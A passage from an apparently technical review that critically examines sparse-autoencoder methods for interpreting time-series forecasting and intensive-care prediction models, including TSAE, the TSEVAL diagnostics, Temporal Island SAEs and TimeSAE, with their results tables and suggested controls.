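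The standard designs also make assumptions that limit which concepts they can isolate, as *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active wherever a weighted sum of the activation's entries exceeds a threshold, so it can isolate a concept only if a linear boundary separates that concept from everything else. If flat, moderate and steep trends lie in that order along one direction, no such latent can be active only for moderate trends. A TopK latent is active only when its value is among the k largest, which allows more complicated boundaries, but a TopK SAE uses the same number of latents at every position, however simple or complicated the pattern there.

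Hindupur and colleagues conclude that an SAE's design should match how the model organises its concepts. Nobody knows in advance how a forecasting model organises its concepts, so an SAE designed around a particular organisation may show that organisation even if the model doesn't have it.

### Shared and private dictionaries

Liu and Xie's design, TSAE, gives every variable a small dictionary of its own in addition to a large one that all variables share. For an activation x from variable c, the reconstruction is

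x̂ = Dₛzₛ + D_c z_c + b

where Dₛ is the shared dictionary, D_c the private one for that variable, and zₛ and z_c are the latent values. On data with seven variables, the standard setting has 1,792 shared latents and 256 private ones per variable. The SAE can therefore use 2,048 latents at any position, but has 3,584 in total.

As in gated SAEs, a gate g decides whether a latent is active and a separate function m estimates its value:

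z = m(x) if g(x) > 0, and otherwise 0

The sparsity penalty applies only to g. A further term penalises changes in the latent values between one patch p and the next:

w × (sum of |zᵢ(p + 1) − zᵢ(p)| over all latents), with w = exp(−r²/2)

Here r is the root-mean-square difference between the two patches after normalisation. The weight w is 0.88 when r is 0.5 and 0.14 when r is 2, so latents can change freely when the series itself changes.

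Because r compares the patches value by value, a perfectly regular cycle can count as a change. For example, with hourly data that follow a pure daily cycle, and patches of 16 values that start eight hours apart, as in the standard PatchTST, the weight is only about 0.2, although the pattern is the same throughout. The penalty therefore mainly favours stability where the series is flat or changes slowly.

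After the main training, Liu and Xie briefly fine-tuned TSAE with an additional loss term that measures how much forecasts made from the reconstructed activations differ from those made from the original activations.

### Lower error, but no better match to patterns

Liu and Xie compared TSAE with four standard designs (ReLU with an L1 penalty, gated, TopK and JumpReLU) on PatchTST, choosing settings with similar numbers of active latents. The table shows averages over three training runs on three of the electricity transformer datasets. Each cell shows TSAE's result, then the best result from the standard designs.

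| Measure | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | ETTm1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error (× 1,000) | 13.4 / 13.6 (L1) | 6.0 / 8.0 (L1) | 10.4 / 11.4 (L1) |
| Change in forecasts (× 1,000) | 5.1 / 5.3 (L1) | 2.7 / 3.7 (L1) | 5.0 / 5.5 (L1) |
| Transition rate | 0.073 / 0.143 (TopK) | 0.050 / 0.055 (gated) | 0.047 / 0.083 (TopK) |
| Selectivity | 0.639 / 0.612 (JumpReLU) | 0.327 / 0.335 (L1) | 0.615 / 0.638 (TopK) |
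| Correlation with a physical pattern | 0.54 / 0.65 (L1) | 0.57 / 0.75 (JumpReLU) | 0.57 / 0.60 (TopK) |
| Calibration error | 0.62 / 0.57 (L1) | 0.60 / 0.52 (JumpReLU) | 0.67 / 0.61 (L1) |

TSAE had the lowest reconstruction error on all three datasets and on a fourth, of weather data, but its 1 per cent lead on ETTh1 is smaller than the variation between training runs. The comparison of how much each method changes the forecasts favours TSAE, because its fine-tuning minimises essentially that change and the standard SAEs had no such stage.

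All five designs reconstructed the activations well enough for forecasting. On ETTh1, even the worst design changed the forecasts by only about 1 per cent of their variance. But each position had roughly 190 to 310 active latents, and activations in the original PatchTST have at most 128 dimensions. If Liu and Xie kept that size, the SAEs used more latents per position than the activation has dimensions, so the low error is much less impressive.

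The transition rate measures how much the latents change between neighbouring patches. The continuity penalty contributes little to TSAE's low rate. Removing it raised the rate by about 6 per cent, while removing the private dictionaries raised it by 39 to 69 per cent. Some of that larger increase may reflect how the rate is calculated, since Liu and Xie note that its scale depends on dictionary width.

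For a fairer comparison, they kept only the 24 most active latents at each position. On ETTh1, neighbouring patches shared about 10 of these 24 latents in TSAE and 7 or 8 in the L1 SAE. TSAE was also more stable on the other two datasets. However, the L1 SAE had the highest transition rate of all the designs, so it was the easiest baseline to beat. On ETTh2, the gated SAE's transition rate was almost as low as TSAE's.

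The selectivity scores are hard to interpret because Liu and Xie do not define "selectivity AUROC", even in the appendix. An AUROC is normally the probability that a positive example scores higher than a negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. On ETTh2, all five designs score about 0.33, which would be worse than guessing by the usual definition. This suggests that the measure means something else. The scores therefore cannot show that any of these SAEs has selective latents.

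The last two measures, correlation and calibration error, come closest to measuring monosemanticity. Both compare latents with eight statistics of the raw patch, including its slope, volatility and spikes. The correlation measures how closely latents follow their best-matching statistic, and the calibration error is the error that remains after fitting one to the other. TSAE did not have the best result on either measure for any of the four datasets.

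The L1 SAE had the lowest calibration error on three of them, although the gate in TSAE is meant to correct the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes. A likely reason is that shrinkage lowers all active values by about the same amount, which hardly affects a correlation or a standardised fit. If so, the calibration error cannot show whether the gate helps.

### Six diagnostics

Liu and Xie also propose TSEVAL, a set of tests for the latents of any SAE trained on a forecasting model:

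| Diagnostic | Question |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | Does the reconstruction preserve the activations? |
| Coherence | Is the latent active mainly in particular variables and stretches of time? |
| Calibration | Does its value follow a measurable property of the series? |
| Forecast sensitivity | How much does removing it from the reconstruction change the forecast error? |
| Hidden control | Does subtracting its direction from the original activation have the same effect? |
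| Input baselines | Does it add anything to methods that rank the input values by importance? |

The tests are separate because a latent can pass one and fail another. For example, a latent could follow the slope closely without affecting the forecast. Coherence and calibration mostly test whether a latent is specific and nameable, while forecast sensitivity and the hidden control test its effect on the output. None of the six tests compares the trained model with one that has random weights.

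Liu and Xie applied the idea of forecast sensitivity to a few latents from one training run. On ETTh1, two shared latents followed the steepness of the series, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.72, and two private ones followed the volatility of their own variable, both with 0.60. The researchers had picked these latents for their high correlations. They then removed selected latents one at a time and compared the shift in the forecast with the shift from removing a control, a latent that was active about as often but followed the pattern less closely. These are the ratios of the two shifts:

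| Latents removed | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | ETTm1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 2.04 | 2.05 | 2.40 |
| Private | 2.97 | 1.06 | 1.30 |

Ablating the shared latents shifted the forecasts at least twice as much as ablating their controls on every dataset. Ablating the private latents did so only on ETTh1, and on ETTh2 the effect was hardly different from that of the controls. This is a better test than an ablation without controls, but the controls are matched only on how often a latent is active, not how strongly. Ablating a latent with values twice as large will tend to shift the forecast about twice as far, whatever the latent represents. The ratios also don't measure the direction of the shift. Ablating a latent for a steep rise should flatten the forecast, while ablating an equally strong control should not.

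### Good reconstruction without superposition

Liu and Xie repeated part of the comparison on two other forecasting models, iTransformer and DLinear, using the ETTh1 dataset. TSAE again had the lowest errors on iTransformer, although the continuity penalty has no effect there because the model treats each variable's whole history as a single position, with no neighbouring patches. On DLinear, gated and JumpReLU SAEs both did better than TSAE.

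The DLinear result matters more for superposition because DLinear is linear throughout, and the purely linear networks that Elhage and colleagues studied never stored more features than they had dimensions. The five SAEs changed DLinear's forecasts by 0.7 to 0.9 per cent of their variance, compared with 0.5 to 1.1 per cent for PatchTST. An SAE with hundreds of active latents can therefore reconstruct a model's representations well even when there is no reason to expect superposition in them.

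DLinear would also be a useful control for interpreting the latents. Every value it computes is a weighted sum of past values, so a DLinear latent that follows slope shows only that slope is easy to calculate from the input. If PatchTST's latents matched the eight statistics no better than DLinear's, the match would be little evidence of what PatchTST had learned.

### Latents with time windows

A more radical redesign builds time and variables into the definition of a latent. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* applies it to models that use the first 48 hours of an intensive-care record to predict whether the patient will die in hospital, return within 30 days or stay longer than a week. The records contain up to 135 variables, such as heart rate, blood tests and drug doses, measured at irregular times.

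The researchers arranged a model's activations in a grid of hours and variables. Each of the 1,280 latents has up to four time windows, or "islands", of the form

exp(−(t − μ)² / 2σ²)

where t is the hour, μ the centre of the window and σ its width. The latent can contribute to the reconstruction only inside its selected windows, whose positions vary from patient to patient. It also has a weight for each variable, and only the three largest weights count in the decoder. Another loss term encourages each latent to draw its variables from one clinical system, such as the kidneys or the lungs, according to a list the researchers supplied. A separate network, trained afterwards, selects the windows that matter most for a patient's prediction.

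One latent combines two blood markers of kidney function with urine output. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled it "Acute Kidney Injury with Oliguria" (low urine output), and patients in whom it was active had about five times the odds of dying of other patients. Another latent, for severe acidosis, includes a type of insulin with no obvious connection to the condition.

Four experienced clinicians rated 30 such labels from 1 to 5, with average scores between 4.07 and 4.40. They agreed only weakly about individual labels, with weighted kappas of 0.11 to 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They saw the same variables and example patients as the language model that wrote the labels. Their ratings are therefore evidence that the labels fit the examples, but not that the prediction model uses these concepts.

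In an ablation to find where the structure comes from, the researchers removed parts of the design and measured how much the prediction changed when they replaced the observations the method ranked as most important. A larger change means the method was better at finding observations the model relies on.

| Version | Change in prediction | Effect on the latents |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 0.149 | 91.9% take at least two variables from one clinical system |
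| No time windows | 0.145 | Activity is almost even over the 48 hours |
| No penalty for mixing systems | 0.184 | Only 36.9% take at least two variables from one system |
| No limit on variables | 0.061 | Each latent uses 22 to 37 variables |

Without the windows, the latents were active almost evenly throughout the stay, but the method was still nearly as good at finding the important observations. Removing the penalty for mixing systems made it better at finding them, but most latents no longer matched a clinical system. An ordinary TopK SAE reached 0.155 after the researchers adapted the selection network and gave it information about the variables. They conclude that the windows and the clinical grouping mainly make the latents easier to read.

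The labels also account for much of the method's advantage in written explanations. For each of 50 predictions, GPT-4o compared an explanation based on these latents with one based on integrated gradients, a standard way to rank input values. It judged the latent-based explanations better at identifying clinical concepts by 33 to 15, with two ties. Without the labels, the result was 24 to 23.

The main variables for each latent are fairly reproducible. When the researchers trained the whole system from different random starts, 77 per cent of matched latents shared at least two of their three main variables, compared with about 1 per cent of random pairs. Which patients activated them was less consistent, with a correlation of 0.41. Across different prediction models, 78 to 88 per cent of matched latents shared two variables, but the correlation fell to between 0.11 and 0.25. The researchers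 infer that the groupings come largely from the data. The penalty may also contribute, because it used the same list of clinical systems every time.

### Explaining a model from its inputs and outputs

Oublal and colleagues' *TimeSAE*, unlike the MOMENT study of the same name, does not decompose a model's activations. Its SAE encodes the input series s and rebuilds it as s̃. The method then gives both versions to the model f and compares the predictions. The loss is

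‖s − s̃‖² + η × (number of active latents) + ‖f(s) − f(s̃)‖² + αA + λB

The third term trains the SAE to rebuild each series so that the model's prediction stays the same. Term A combines latents from different series, decodes the combination and trains the SAE so that encoding the result gives the same latents again. Term B changes latent values and trains the SAE so that the same change affects predictions similarly across series. The method needs only the model's predictions, so it also works on a commercial model such as TimeGPT, which users can access only over the internet.

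The terms that involve the model's predictions substantially improve the method's ability to locate the important parts of a series. On artificial data where those parts are known, the full method scored 0.74. It scored 0.52 with only the reconstruction and sparsity terms, and 0.53 without the term that compares predictions.

The method's faithfulness score is less convincing. It measures the difference between the prediction for the original series and the prediction after the researchers remove the relevant latents. As in the ablations of Chronos, this difference includes any error from the reconstruction itself, so a poor reconstruction could raise the score.

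Oublal and colleagues write that "sparsity is a regularizer, not an explanation", and that a direction found by an SAE need not have a predictable effect on the output. That is a fair criticism of studies that only look at what activates a latent. But their method cannot show which features a model represents internally, because it would give the same explanation for any two models that make the same predictions for every series, even if one were a transformer and the other a linear formula. A latent in this method is a pattern in the input that affects the prediction, and the model may or may not represent that pattern as a unit.

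### Imposed or discovered structure

TSAE and the Temporal Island SAE decompose activations, but some properties that make their latents look monosemantic come from how the SAEs are designed. A private latent in TSAE is active for only one variable because the SAE never uses it for the others. Liu and Xie accept this and call the variable scope of private latents "architectural". Their coherence test is therefore uninformative for private latents.

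The reason not to attribute this structure to the model is stronger for PatchTST. It processes each variable separately with the same weights, so two variables with the same past values get the same activations. TSAE could still describe those activations with different latents, because it receives the variable's identity separately. Its private dictionaries may capture real differences in how the variables behave, but they can't be detecting PatchTST's internal label for the variable, because it has none.

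The intensive-care models do receive the identity of each variable, so they could have features for particular variables or clinical systems. But the ablation suggests that the time windows and the clinical grouping come mostly from the SAE. When the researchers stopped imposing them, both largely disappeared, while the method remained as good at finding what the predictions depend on.

Imposing structure can help if a model really has features of a certain shape, because an SAE with the right constraint may find them from less data or describe them with fewer latents. If the constraint doesn't reduce accuracy, that shows only that the activations can be described that way, and a different description may fit them equally well. It would be more informative if the constraint improved the reconstruction of new data without adding capacity to the SAE.

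Liu and Xie's comparison does not establish this, because TSAE has more latents in total than the standard SAEs. A suitable control would assign TSAE's private dictionaries to random groups of positions instead of to variables. If the error stayed as low, the advantage would come from the extra latents. If grouping by variable gave a lower error, repeating the comparison on a PatchTST with random weights would show whether that benefit depends on training.

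Researchers could also look for the structure by training a standard SAE, which does not impose it. They could count the latents that respond mainly to one variable or stay active through one event, then compare this count with the count for a randomly initialised model.

The last step is to change the input or the activation and predict the result. In an intensive-care model, researchers could present the same measurements under another variable's name, and a latent for the original variable should become inactive. They could also move a period of kidney failure six hours later in the record. A latent for kidney failure should become active six hours later, even in an SAE without time windows. Removing that latent's contribution during the period of kidney failure should also change the predicted risk more than removing an equally large contribution at another time.
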